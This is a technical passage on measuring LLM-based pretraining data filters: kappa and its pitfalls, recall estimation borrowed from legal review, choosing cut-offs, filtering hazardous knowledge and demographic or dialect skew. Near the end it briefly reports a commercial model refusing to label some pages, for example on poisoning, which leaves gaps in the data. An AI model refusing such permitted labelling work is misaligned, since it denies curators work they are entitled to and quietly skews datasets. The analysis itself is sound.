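An average also hid losses when Essential AI tested whether it could remove the student's prompt and shorten its answers without losing accuracy. On random documents, average kappa across eight categories was 0.62 with the full prompt and long answers and 0.63 for the short version, so the company concluded that the change did little or no harm. However, kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.50 for missing content and from 0.31 to 0.20 for extraction artifacts, while it rose from 0.56 to 0.68 for one of the Bloom categories. On science and technology documents, the average was 0.65 for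 both versions, but kappa for extraction artifacts fell from 0.48 to 0.21. The comparison is imperfect because one training run crashed and the short version had seen more documents by the point of comparison. Still, a curator who cared about damaged text would probably have kept the prompt. More training data didn't improve agreement on extraction artifacts either, as kappa was 0.28 after 12 billion tokens and 0.27 after 82 billion.

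### Why kappa can swing so much

In an appendix, Essential AI breaks some of these kappas down into observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance:

| Category and documents | Observed agreement, teacher → student | Chance agreement, teacher → student | Kappa, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education level, random | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.79 |
| Extraction artifacts, random | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.27 |
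| Technical correctness, science | 0.77 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.51 → 0.75 |
| Reasoning depth, random | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.67 → 0.87 |

When chance agreement is 0.91, the formula for kappa divides by only 0.09, so a difference of one percentage point in observed agreement changes kappa by 0.11. This explains why the student has a lower kappa than the teacher for education level, even though it disagreed with the gold models half as often.

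Essential AI says that kappa exaggerates the student's drop on extraction artifacts, since observed agreement fell by only 14 points, from 93% to 79%. That seems too generous to the student, because disagreements tripled, from 7% of documents to 21%. Labels assigned at random in the student's usual proportions would have agreed with the teacher 71% of the time, so 79% is a weak result by either measure.

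The student's improvement on technical correctness is harder to interpret. The teacher's mistakes may be partly random, and a student trained on millions of its labels could average them out and become more accurate. But chance agreement also rose, from 0.55 for the teacher to 0.78 for the student. Both models were compared with the same gold labels, so the rise must come from the student's own labels. The student must be choosing the most common labels more often, or giving two labels where the teacher gave one. Either makes a match more likely, because one shared label counts as agreement. Kappa corrects for an estimate of this chance agreement, and the student's kappa is still higher than the teacher's.

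The measure can count a match on a label that Essential AI's filters don't use, though. Suppose a gold model labels a document "highly correct", while the student's primary label is "mostly correct" and its secondary one is "highly correct". This kappa counts that as agreement, but the company's Top Math filter would drop the document because it looks only at the primary label for correctness. Essential AI also tried a stricter version that gives partial credit for partial overlap, so this document would count as half an agreement. The stricter version produced fewer large swings, but the company didn't publish its scores because they didn't change any decision that it based on averages.

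### Kappa for rare subjects

Kappa also depends on how common the subject is. A student that is right on 95% of qualifying pages and 95% of all others would get these scores:

| Share of pages that qualify | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.26 |
| 0.5% | 9% | 0.15 |

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. The low kappa in the last row is a fair warning to someone building a dataset, because 91% of the pages kept would be wrong. But because kappa depends on how common the subject is, a student with a kappa of 0.7 on a rare subject can be much more accurate than one with a kappa of 0.8 on a common subject. The same student will also get a higher kappa on a test sample with extra positives than on the corpus.

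When a category has many labels, its kappa mostly reflects the common ones. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* reports a kappa of 0.81 for the narrower subject labels on 2,017 random documents. Mathematics makes up about 0.5% of the corpus, so roughly ten of those documents would be about mathematics. The student could mislabel all ten with hardly any effect on the kappa, so a curator who wants mathematics needs a separate measure of agreement on that label.

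### Agreement on ordered grades

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense for grades. Labelling an "excellent" page "good" is a smaller mistake than labelling it "unacceptable". For the 11 properties of propella-1 that have ordered grades, Idahl and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which measures how far apart two grades are and squares the distance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between the two labellers' grades) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

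A mistake of two grades counts four times as much as a mistake of one.

Weighted kappa can overrate a filter because it gives little weight to one-grade mistakes, even when they cross the cut-off, and only mistakes that cross the cut-off change the dataset. Suppose a test set has 20 pages at each grade from 0 to 4, and the curator keeps pages graded 3 or 4. A student gives every grade-3 page a 2 and grades the rest correctly. Its weighted kappa is 0.95 and its ordinary kappa is 0.75, but it has dropped half the pages that the curator wanted. Whichever kappa is used, the curator still needs to convert the grades to "keep" and "drop" at the chosen cut-off and count the errors.

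Idahl and colleagues used two more measures for the other properties. They scored the detection of personal information by F1. For properties that can have several labels, such as content type, they divided the number of labels that both models assigned by the number that at least one assigned. If the reference labels are "instructional" and "reference" and the student assigns only "instructional", it scores 0.5. The overall score is an average over all 17 properties they evaluated.

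The propella-1 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.779 overall against Gemini-3-Pro's labels, and the one with 0.6 billion scored 0.729. The larger model scored higher than Gemini-3-Flash, even though Gemini-3-Flash is from the same family as Gemini-3-Pro and had the full rubric in its prompt. Similarly, SIEVE's student, a small model trained for the task, agreed with a strong model more closely than the general-purpose GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

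The overall score is useful for ranking models on this test, but hard to interpret otherwise. A score of 0 means chance agreement on some properties and no overlap on others, so 0.779 doesn't mean that the model agrees with the teacher 77.9% of the time. Small differences in the score mean little. Running the 4-billion-parameter model with less precise arithmetic raised its score from 0.779 to 0.783, but doing the same with the 1.7-billion-parameter model lowered its score from 0.737 to 0.731. A curator who plans to filter on reasoning and commercial bias should look up the scores for those two properties, which Idahl and colleagues plot separately.

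### A test for the beekeeping student

A curator can avoid most of these problems with a modest budget. For the beekeeping student, the test might go as follows:

1. Before training, set aside 20,000 random pages, and keep other pages from the same websites out of the training data. If 1% of pages pass, this provides about 200 passes. Pages that active learning chose for labelling won't do.
2. Have the teacher judge every page once, which would cost about $100 at GPT-4o's price. Then have it judge a random few hundred again, plus extra passes, to measure how often it changes each verdict. Repeating only the calls on which the student disagreed would inflate the student's score, because a new verdict could turn a disagreement into a match but never the reverse.
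3. Report all four counts: passes kept, passes dropped, fails kept and fails dropped. Anyone can then work out precision, balanced accuracy or kappa from them, along with the margins of error.
4. Divide the kept pages into bands by the student's score, and have the teacher judge a sample from each band.
5. Sort the same sample by type of page, such as shop pages, forum threads and news reports, and compare the error rates.
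6. Have a person read some of the disagreements and some of the agreements without seeing either verdict. The agreements are the only place to find mistakes that the student has copied from the teacher.

Suppose the student keeps 11,000 pages out of every million, and step 4 gives these results:

| Student's score | Pages kept | Teacher judges | Teacher passes | Estimated fails among pages kept |
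|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 6,000 | 200 | 190 | 300 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 200 | 150 | 750 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 1,200 |

The teacher passed 420 of the 600 sampled pages, or 70%. The bands differ in size, however, and weighting them by size gives a precision of about 80%. The lowest band holds less than a fifth of the kept pages but more than half of the errors, so it's the best place to spend money on further labels.

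Sorting by type may show a different pattern. If the sample includes 60 news reports and the teacher passed only 15 of them, the student probably hasn't learned the rule about pesticide bans and may make the same mistake at high scores too. A stricter cut-off would then remove useful forum threads along with the news. Having the teacher label a few hundred more news reports and then retraining the student would be better.

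## Estimating what was missed and choosing the cut-off

Pages that a filter wrongly keeps are easy to find because they are in the dataset. A curator can get a usable estimate of precision within a day by reading 200 kept pages. Missed pages are harder to find because they are scattered among everything the filter rejected. If one rejected page in 500 is relevant, the curator has to read about 100,000 rejected pages to find 200 relevant ones.

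A random test set contains some missed pages, but too few to estimate recall precisely if the subject is very rare. If only 0.1% of pages qualified, the beekeeping curator's 20,000 test pages would include about 20 of them, and a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Recall on trusted websites

Essential AI estimated recall without labelling pages one by one. It listed websites where a person judged at least 90% of the pages to be about the subject. It counted every page from these sites as relevant and measured recall as the share of those pages that the filter kept.

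For mathematics, *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* lists 42 sites (one of them twice), including an encyclopaedia of mathematics, the question pages of Math StackExchange and Terence Tao's blog. These sites supplied 16,199 of the 104.6 million documents the teacher labelled. Essential AI tested the student on a fresh sample of 102.6 million documents, of which 12,835 came from the listed sites. It also trained simple baselines with fastText, a fast classifier that relies on words and short phrases.

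| Filter | Pages kept from trusted sites | Share of all documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, teacher's subject label | 98.0% | 0.50% |
| Mathematics, student's subject label | 97.6% | 0.52% |
| Mathematics, fastText with a cut-off of 0.5 | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics, fastText with a cut-off of 0.1 | 98.5% | 47.9% |
| Web code, teacher's subject label | 96.5% | 7.5% |
| Web code, fastText | 25.2% | 6.4% |

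The last column matters because a filter can reach 100% recall by keeping everything. The fastText baseline matched the teacher on mathematics only by keeping almost half the corpus.

The baselines were easy to beat, though. The code baseline was trained on the documentation of software packages, while most of the trusted code sites are forums. Its recall of 25.2% may be low mainly because forum threads don't read like documentation.

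Testing a filter on trusted sites also overstates how much it catches. People choose sites they know, and these are usually devoted to the subject and full of its vocabulary. A physics lesson with a long derivation, or a puzzle on a teacher's blog, is harder to recognise and less likely to be on a listed site. The filter kept about 523,000 documents from the teacher's sample, and only about 3% of them came from the trusted sites. The 98.0% does not measure how many mathematics pages the filter missed on other sites.

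The result is much worse with a different reference set, FineMath 3+, which is the part of FineMath with scores of 3 or higher. When Essential AI applied its labels to this set, only 61.9% of the documents had mathematics as a subject. Many of the others were about physics or economics. Those documents count as misses if the goal is to find pages that teach mathematical reasoning, but might not if the goal is to find pages about mathematics.

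The 98% recall on the trusted sites also covers only the subject label. Essential AI's Top Math dataset applies extra conditions, which leave only 19.8 million of the 116 million documents labelled as mathematics. Because these conditions deliberately exclude some mathematics documents, the dataset's recall on those sites could be far below 98%.

The method works best for comparing filters, since all of them are tested on the same pages. Someone building a beekeeping dataset could make the test harder by adding a farming magazine's beekeeping column or a government agency's bee pages to the obvious bee forums. Recall should also be calculated separately for each site, because a single large forum could dominate the overall figure.

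### Sampling the rejected pages

The alternative is to read a random sample of what the filter rejected. Suppose a student filters 100 million pages and keeps 500,000. Readers find that 90% of the kept pages qualify, so the dataset contains about 450,000 relevant pages. They then read 2,000 of the 99.5 million rejected pages and find that 4 qualify, or 0.2%, which puts the number of missed pages at about 199,000.

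estimated recall = 450,000 / (450,000 + 199,000) = 69%

This estimate depends on just four relevant pages. When a sample contains 4, the 95% range for the average number in samples of that size is 1.1 to 10.2. The student may therefore have missed between 54,000 and 509,000 relevant pages, which puts recall between about 47% and 89%.

Smaller samples can be badly misleading. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this problem in searches of legal documents, where lawyers must show that they found most of the relevant evidence. In one example, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is therefore 25%. A tester who reads 100 of the documents left behind should find about 3 relevant ones. Finding 2 raises the estimate to 33%, finding 1 raises it to 50%, and finding none raises it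 to 100%. Finding 4 lowers it only to 20%. Because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates, the estimate averages 31%.

Webber points out that this can reward people for checking less, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document. In the example with 100 million pages, a curator who read only 200 rejected pages would find no relevant ones about two times out of three, and could then report perfect recall.

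Lawyers call the share of relevant documents in the rejected pile *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that early work in the field settled on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. Elusion in the example is only 0.2%. If it were 2.2%, which is within that margin, the student would have missed 2.2 million pages and its recall would be 17%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for implying that such samples estimate recall with the same small margin.

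Elusion can also be low when a filter misses many qualifying pages. In the example, only 0.65% of all pages qualify, so a filter that rejected every page would have an elusion of 0.65%.

To estimate recall to within 5 points, the curator would need to find about 70 missed pages, which means reading about 35,000 rejected ones. GPT-4o could judge that many for about $175, but its mistakes would matter more than usual here. If it wrongly accepted 0.3% of the irrelevant pages, the estimate would include almost 300,000 false misses, and the estimated recall would fall from 69% to 47%. A person should therefore check every supposed miss. This takes little time because there are few of them, but it doesn't find relevant pages that GPT-4o also rejects.

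### Using the student's scores to narrow the range

Most rejected pages have nothing to do with the subject, so reading them at random is slow. Webber recommends sampling in groups, and the curator can use score bands here too, as in the beekeeping test of precision. Suppose the student keeps pages that score at least 0.5, and the curator divides the 2,000 readings like this:

| Student's score | Rejected pages | Pages read | Relevant | Estimated misses |
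|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 60 | 150,000 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 8,500,000 | 400 | 2 | 42,500 |
| Below 0.01 | 90,000,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 99,500,000 | 2,000 | 62 | 192,500 |

Estimated recall is now 70%, almost the same as before, but it is based on 62 relevant pages. To calculate a range, Webber recommends using the samples to simulate many plausible numbers of relevant documents in each pile, calculating recall for each simulation, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This gives a range of roughly 53% to 74% here, compared with 49% to 87% for the single random sample.

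Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band. Finding nothing relevant in 1,200 pages is compatible with up to about one relevant page in 400, which would be 225,000 of the band's 90 million pages. If another 4,000 pages from this band also contained nothing relevant, the range would narrow to about 60% to 75%.

Pages of a kind the student never learned to recognise, such as those on beekeeping law, would also end up in the lowest band. Skipping that band because the student is confident about it would make these pages impossible to find. A keyword search within the band can help, but only for pages that use the expected words.

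*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a different kind of rare page. Reflection, the company that built the Beam language model, converted PDF files to text with a model that sometimes got stuck repeating itself. To test a detector for these failures, Reflection oversampled the pages most at risk and used weights to correct for the oversampling. The detector had a recall of 92.0% and a precision of 89.5%.

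### Losses before the classifier runs

Both methods usually start from the pages that reached the classifier. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* argues that recall should cover the whole effort, and objects to vendors who test the classifier but exempt the keyword search that discarded documents beforehand. Web pipelines have the same gap, because most of them clean the crawl before they classify it. Essential AI's earlier steps removed 90.5% of its documents:

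| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 101 crawls | 248.4 billion | |
| Remove exact duplicates | 91.7 billion | 63.1% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 70.5 billion | 23.1% |
| Remove text not in English | 34.8 billion | 50.8% |
| Remove low-quality documents | 23.6 billion | 32.1% |

Most of this is no loss to someone who wants English text, since a duplicate adds little when another copy remains. The last step is more worrying because it removed almost a third of the English documents using rules that don't measure whether a page is useful. If the rules removed beekeeping pages at the average rate, a student with 98% recall would find only 67% of the distinct English beekeeping pages in the crawls.

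Some of these rules apply to every document, such as those against pages with fewer than 50 words or a lot of repeated text. Others drop a page if more than 60% of its words contain no letters, if more than ten of its words are on a list of obscene words, or if it doesn't look enough like English. Pages that seem to be about mathematics or web code are exempt from this second group. No other subject is exempt, so a table of drug doses could fail for having too many numbers, and a page on sexual health could fail for its vocabulary. The trusted-site tests couldn't detect these losses, because Essential AI ran them on documents that had already passed the rules.

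Reflection measured how much text such rules can remove by applying the standard quality filters from MassiveWeb, an earlier DeepMind dataset, to the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen for Beam. The filters would have removed 80–88% of the text in each subject, about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. Reflection therefore sorts pages by subject first and cleans each subject with its own rules.

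Another remedy is to remove bad lines instead of whole pages. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) found that adding a standard set of page-level filters cut their English text from 42.4 to 23.4 billion tokens. When they dropped one of these filters and deleted unwanted lines, such as menus, they kept 27.2 billion tokens, and a small model trained on the result scored higher. Deleting the advertisements around a forum thread, for example, could save the useful part of a page that would otherwise be lost.

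A curator can measure these losses by looking up the trusted sites in the raw crawl and counting how many of their pages survive each step. A page should count as lost only if no copy of it remains. If one rule removes far more pages on the subject than average, the curator can loosen it, as Essential AI did for mathematics.

### Pages the archive never held

A filter can't find pages that the archive doesn't contain. *Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for such pages. Starting from the word "Mathematics", a language model produced 405 subtopics and 4,816 search queries. The researchers grouped the search results by hostname, such as cs.cmu.edu, and crawled up to 500 pages from each of 10,000 hosts. They then scored the pages with FineMath's classifier and continued crawling only the 1,146 hosts where at least 10% of pages scored 3 or more.

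In the full crawl, 21.9% of the scored pages reached that level, compared with 0.31% in a random sample of 100,000 documents from RedPajama-v2, a large dataset made from Common Crawl. A crawler aimed at mathematics therefore wastes much less effort than a filter that has to process every page. These figures don't show that the crawl found more of the web's mathematics, because nobody knows how much there is.

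Garg and colleagues give a better indication of what archives lack. They looked up 1,000 addresses from their own crawl in Common Crawl's index, which had no record of 63.2% of them. Common Crawl had usually visited the host but not that page, and only 3.3% of the addresses were on hosts it had never visited. The true share of missing text may be lower, because the search was for exact addresses and the same text may be archived under another one.

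The directed crawl starts from search results, so it can miss sites that rank badly, and it abandons any host whose pages FineMath's classifier scores low. The share of relevant pages also falls as the crawl goes deeper into a host. On an average host, 39% of the first 500 pages scored 3 or more, but only about 15% did after 20,000 pages. A curator who wants as many relevant pages as possible should keep crawling past the point where most pages are irrelevant.

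The shares of relevant pages kept at each stage multiply. If an archive holds half of the web's beekeeping pages, the cleaning rules keep 80% of those, and the student finds 70% of the pages that remain, the dataset contains 28% of the beekeeping pages on the web. Raising the student's share to 90% would increase that to 36%.

### What a lower cut-off costs

Once the curator has sampled both piles, they can also use the score bands to estimate precision and recall at a different cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 in the earlier example would add a million pages, of which about 150,000 qualify. Recall would rise from 70% to 93%, but precision would fall from 90% to 40%.

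Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose missing a relevant page is *k* times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one, and a page has a probability *p* of being relevant. Dropping it has an expected cost of *p* × *k*, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Keeping it is better when:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If a miss and a wrong inclusion are equally bad, the curator should keep pages that are more likely than not to be relevant. If a miss is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of relevance is enough. Only 15% of the pages scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 are relevant, so adding the whole band is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 5.7 times as bad as a wrong inclusion. Pages near 0.5 are probably more relevant than those near 0.1, so sampling narrower bands might identify a better cut-off in between. The curator has to estimate the chance of relevance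 from these samples, because a student's score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance.

### A filter that rejects most suitable pages

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, treated wrong inclusions as much worse than misses. They wanted a language model trained only on material suitable for American elementary schools, up to grade 5, so they could study how it learns anything more advanced. A few pages on quantum mechanics could spoil the experiment, while losing a suitable page about frogs does little harm.

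Their pipeline applies several filters in sequence and keeps only the pages that pass all of them. A vocabulary check removes text with too many words that children usually learn after age 12. Two classifiers trained on a language model's labels then estimate the grade level. Next, a rule drops any page with advanced mathematical notation, and the last filter removes pages with terms typical of higher grades.

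Li and colleagues tested the pipeline on two collections of texts with known grade levels. It kept about 35% of the suitable texts in the first and 42% in the second. It kept none of the unsuitable texts in the first and 2.48% of the 6,000 in the second. Only three of the unsuitable texts it kept contained concepts that were actually too advanced. The second result is more convincing because the researchers had used the first collection while building the pipeline.

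The losses were acceptable because the pipeline started with FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens and needed only 88 billion. But the suitable texts it rejected were longer and had harder vocabulary than those it kept, so the dataset probably contains too little of the most difficult material that fifth-graders read.

Requiring a page to pass several filters lowers recall. If each of five filters keeps 80% of the suitable pages and their errors are independent, only 33% pass all five. Gowtham and colleagues instead kept a page if either of two classifiers accepted it. If two classifiers each find 70% of the suitable pages and their errors are independent, together they would find 91%, but the dataset would also contain every page that either one wrongly accepted.

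Adding a classifier therefore means choosing the cut-offs again. Gowtham and colleagues tried several pairs of cut-offs, trained a small model on the text that each pair selected, and chose the pair with the best results. One of the classifiers came from an earlier project, and its cut-off in the winning pair was stricter than the one that project had used. The other classifier had learned to favour text resembling questions from the benchmarks the researchers used to compare the pairs, so the comparison may have favoured the text it selected.

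### Weighing quality against volume

For a general training corpus, the size of the dataset matters too. Reflection had language models score thousands of random documents in each subject for quality, from 0 to 4, and used these scores to compare possible filters:

filter efficiency = (average quality of kept text − average quality of all text) / share of text removed

Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Suppose the average quality is 2.0. A rule that removes 20% of the text and raises the average to 2.2 has an efficiency of 1.0, while a rule that removes 50% and raises it to 2.3 has an efficiency of 0.6. Reflection applied efficient rules one at a time, each after people had looked at the text it would remove, and stopped when the remaining rules would have raised quality too little for the amount of text they removed. It then used classifiers to further filter every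 subject except mathematics.

| Subject | After removing duplicates | After rules | After classifiers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 trillion tokens | 0.30 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Code | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 39% |
| Science and engineering | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 57% |
| Other English text | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 14% |

The large differences between subjects make the sorting step important. Reflection tuned its subject classifiers for high precision, which usually means missing more pages. If the mathematics classifier misses a page and no other technical classifier selects it, the page goes into the general English pile, where filtering keeps only 14% of the text. The page might still pass, but it would be judged by rules that Reflection designed for ordinary web pages.

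The best cut-off also depends on how much text the model needs. Reflection divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers of equal size and trained models of increasing size on different numbers of tiers. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, and the largest with the top six. A larger training run would have to repeat a small selection many times, so adding slightly worse text becomes more attractive. Reflection kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the text, for Beam, which was larger still. A curator who chooses a cut-off by training small models may therefore discard text that a larger model could use.

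### Filtering to remove hazardous knowledge

Some developers use the same kind of filter to keep certain information out of the training data, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Pages the filter misses stay in the dataset, and harmless pages it wrongly flags are removed. Even a few misses may matter a lot, because models can learn facts that appear only rarely in their training data, as Li and colleagues note.

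In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strongest filter used a keyword screen to remove 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. A weaker version ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. This second check can restore harmless biology pages but can't catch hazardous ones that the keyword screen missed, so the filter's overall recall can't exceed that of the keyword screen.

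Removing too much did little harm in these experiments, since the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that filtering is harder to get right for knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses. It suggests that a developer could later teach a filtered model some of the removed material at reasonable cost, which would make excessive removal easier to correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

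Developers can also label suspicious pages instead of removing them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a flagged page stays in the training data with an added reflection on its content. The project's classifier rates how harmful a page is from 0 to 5. Of 975 pages rated 5, an audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% harmless. The project could accept such low precision because a false alarm only adds a reflection to a harmless page. The audit left out pages rated below 3, so the number of harmful pages the classifier missed is unknown.

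Testing whether a model lacks the removed knowledge gives indirect evidence about what the filter missed, but the test has to be independent of the filter. *DETER* (2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous subjects, sorted some of its test pages with the same classifier that filtered the training data. If that classifier fails to recognise a branch of medicine, pages on that branch stay in the training data and are also missing from the medical test set. *DETER* therefore also used outside collections and benchmarks, though these don't cover every branch either.

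## When one model's idea of quality shapes the whole dataset

A filter can find most of the relevant pages and still miss almost every relevant page of one kind. This happens when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, and neither overall recall nor agreement with the teacher reveals the gap.

If a corpus contains 18,000 articles and 2,000 forum threads that are useful to beekeepers, a teacher that wrongly rejects a random 10% of these pages loses about 1,800 articles and 200 threads. Another teacher might accept every article but reject every thread because it rates chatty writing as low quality. Both teachers lose 2,000 of the 20,000 useful pages, so both have a recall of 90%, but the second teacher's dataset contains no forum threads.

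Distillation widens the gap between the two datasets. The first teacher's mistakes are random, so its student can't predict them from the page. That student would probably keep nearly all 20,000 pages and disagree with its teacher on about 2,000 of them. Dropping forum threads is an easy rule to learn, so the second teacher's student could match every verdict, which would give it the higher agreement score even though its dataset is worse.

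A mild preference can matter if the cut-off is strict. Suppose articles and threads both have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but threads score half a standard deviation lower on average. A cut-off at the articles' average keeps 50% of articles and 31% of threads, so an article is 1.6 times as likely to be kept. Raising the cut-off by two standard deviations keeps 2.3% of articles and 0.6% of threads, and the ratio rises to 3.7. FineWeb-Edu kept less than a tenth of FineWeb's text, which is strict enough for small preferences to have large effects.

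### Whose pages the older filters removed

The first evidence of skew came from filters that learned quality from examples, such as GPT-3's. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested that filter on articles from US high school newspapers. It was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from large schools in wealthy, educated, urban areas. The ratings didn't match factuality or literary acclaim.

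Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this to the wider web in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, and used those pages to infer the sites' topics, their locations and their creators' occupations. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Some measured quality and others checked whether the text was in English.

If a filter ignored topic, keeping the top-scoring 10% of pages would keep about 10% of each topic. Lucy and colleagues found that a replica of GPT-3's filter kept 27% of pages from news and media sites at this setting. A filter trained only on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of those pages and 43% of pages by game developers. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, the GPT-3 replica removed 33% of pages by home inspectors, which somebody building a dataset on house repairs would probably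 want to keep.

The results only partly fitted the expected pattern. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations did score lower, though the effect was small. But nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations, even though organisations can pay editors, and a country's wealth was not significantly linked to its pages' scores. The clearest regional skew was in the checks for whether a page was in English, which run before the language model judges a page. One of these checks was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were bilingual, and others were in English but full of foreign names.

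*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still cites these two studies for the finding that quality filters exclude communities and topics. But both studies tested filters without a written criterion, so they can't show whether writing one helps.

### Skew under a written prompt

FineWeb-Edu has a written prompt but is also skewed. According to Idahl and colleagues, its creators' analysis showed that the filter favours education, history and science and removes entertainment, business and travel. Part of the skew is intended, since the prompt is about school curricula, but a curator who downloads the result as "high-quality web text" may not expect it.

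A change in the mix of topics is harder to explain as intended when the same scale has opposite effects on two corpora. Negoiță and colleagues compared their Romanian version of FineWeb-Edu with English text. Pages about food and dining made up similar shares of the two corpora before filtering. Filtering for educational value increased their share in Romanian and reduced it in English, although both filters used the same 0 to 5 scale. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the scale alone. It may have arisen because the two projects used different teacher models, prompts and student models, or because different classifiers assigned the topic labels. Romanian food pages may also be more educational than English ones.

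Dialect is another possible source of skew. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters, some of them classifiers and others language models that gave ratings. They used web texts in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, and in the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. An automatic detector identified about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a share roughly thirty times lower.

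That drop probably overstates the loss of real dialect writing. When native speakers checked texts that the detector had picked out of C4, they found features of the dialect in only 23–45% of them, depending on the detector's confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers, which a reasonable filter should drop. The African American texts in the test of the 16 filters were also about a third shorter on average. Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all model-based filters give higher scores to longer pages, so the 13 filters might have penalised short texts as well as dialect.

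### Informal writing, opinion and machine-written text

A language model can label ordinary writing as poor quality when nobody defines the term for it. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to go through 20,000 web documents and mark each line as clean or invent a label for what was wrong with it. Many of the 547 resulting labels are uncontroversial, such as "copyright notice" and "excessive symbols". But the 50 most frequent also include "informal language", "personal opinion" and "emotional content", which describe how people normally write in forums and reviews.

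The researchers read samples and restored lines whose labels covered mostly good text. Two people then checked 726 lines, and their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.79 and 0.60. These scores are weaker support than they look because both people saw the model's labels and only had to correct those they disagreed with. People are more likely to accept a debatable label than to choose it themselves.

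Another study Henriksson worked on, *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that opinion is worth keeping. The researchers sorted web text by register, linguists' term for a type of text used in a particular situation, such as a recipe, an interview or a news report. They then trained 12 small language models, each on a single register. The model trained on opinion, which included reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, came fourth, well ahead of the one trained on news. A model trained on the unfiltered mixture did better than all 12. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a whole opinion blog is different from a stray line of opinion on another page. Together, they suggest that a judge given no definition of quality could remove text that helps a model.

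Language models tend to favour text like their own, and this could also affect how they judge web pages. A teacher model could prefer a generated article on swarm control to a beekeeper's account with the same advice. To test for this, a curator could have the teacher rewrite 200 human-written pages without adding or removing information, then judge both versions. If the rewritten pages pass noticeably more often, the teacher is favouring their style.

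### What a specialist stands to lose

A general idea of quality may penalise the pages that the curator of a specialised dataset needs most. Idahl and colleagues give legal analysis and technical specifications as examples of text that can score low on educational value despite careful reasoning. GPT-4o mini's labels for low-quality lines included "technical description" and "legal reference". Some of those lines were probably clutter, but a curator of legal or engineering text would have to check.

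Practitioners and teachers also want different pages. FineWeb-Edu's scale reserves its highest score for material with nothing complex in it. A lesson on the honeybee's life cycle, which a schoolteacher would choose, could earn that score. An official guide to recognising and reporting foulbrood, a serious bacterial disease of bee larvae, probably wouldn't, although a bee inspector would choose it over the lesson. Because "high quality" depends on the reader, the prompt has to specify who the reader is.

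The judges that Essential AI tested agreed less on technical correctness than on any other category, so a filter for correctness depends more on the choice of judge than a filter for subject does.

When a commercial model refuses to label some pages, as happened with propella-1, the refusals can also leave a gap in the data. If an automated pipeline skips those pages, the student model has no examples from which to learn how to label similar ones. If the pipeline counts a refusal as a rejection, the student learns to reject pages on that subject. Someone collecting toxicology text might find that the model refused to label 1% of all pages but 30% of those about poisoning. Logging refusals as a separate outcome and counting them by topic would reveal the problem, and another model or a person could then label the pages.

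Filters against harmful text can also remove specialist material. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters for training data and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs). One filter flagged a sentence on how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. Two annotators judged 500 sentences in the audit, and practical information was one of their most common reasons for keeping a sentence.

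### Splitting one score into several

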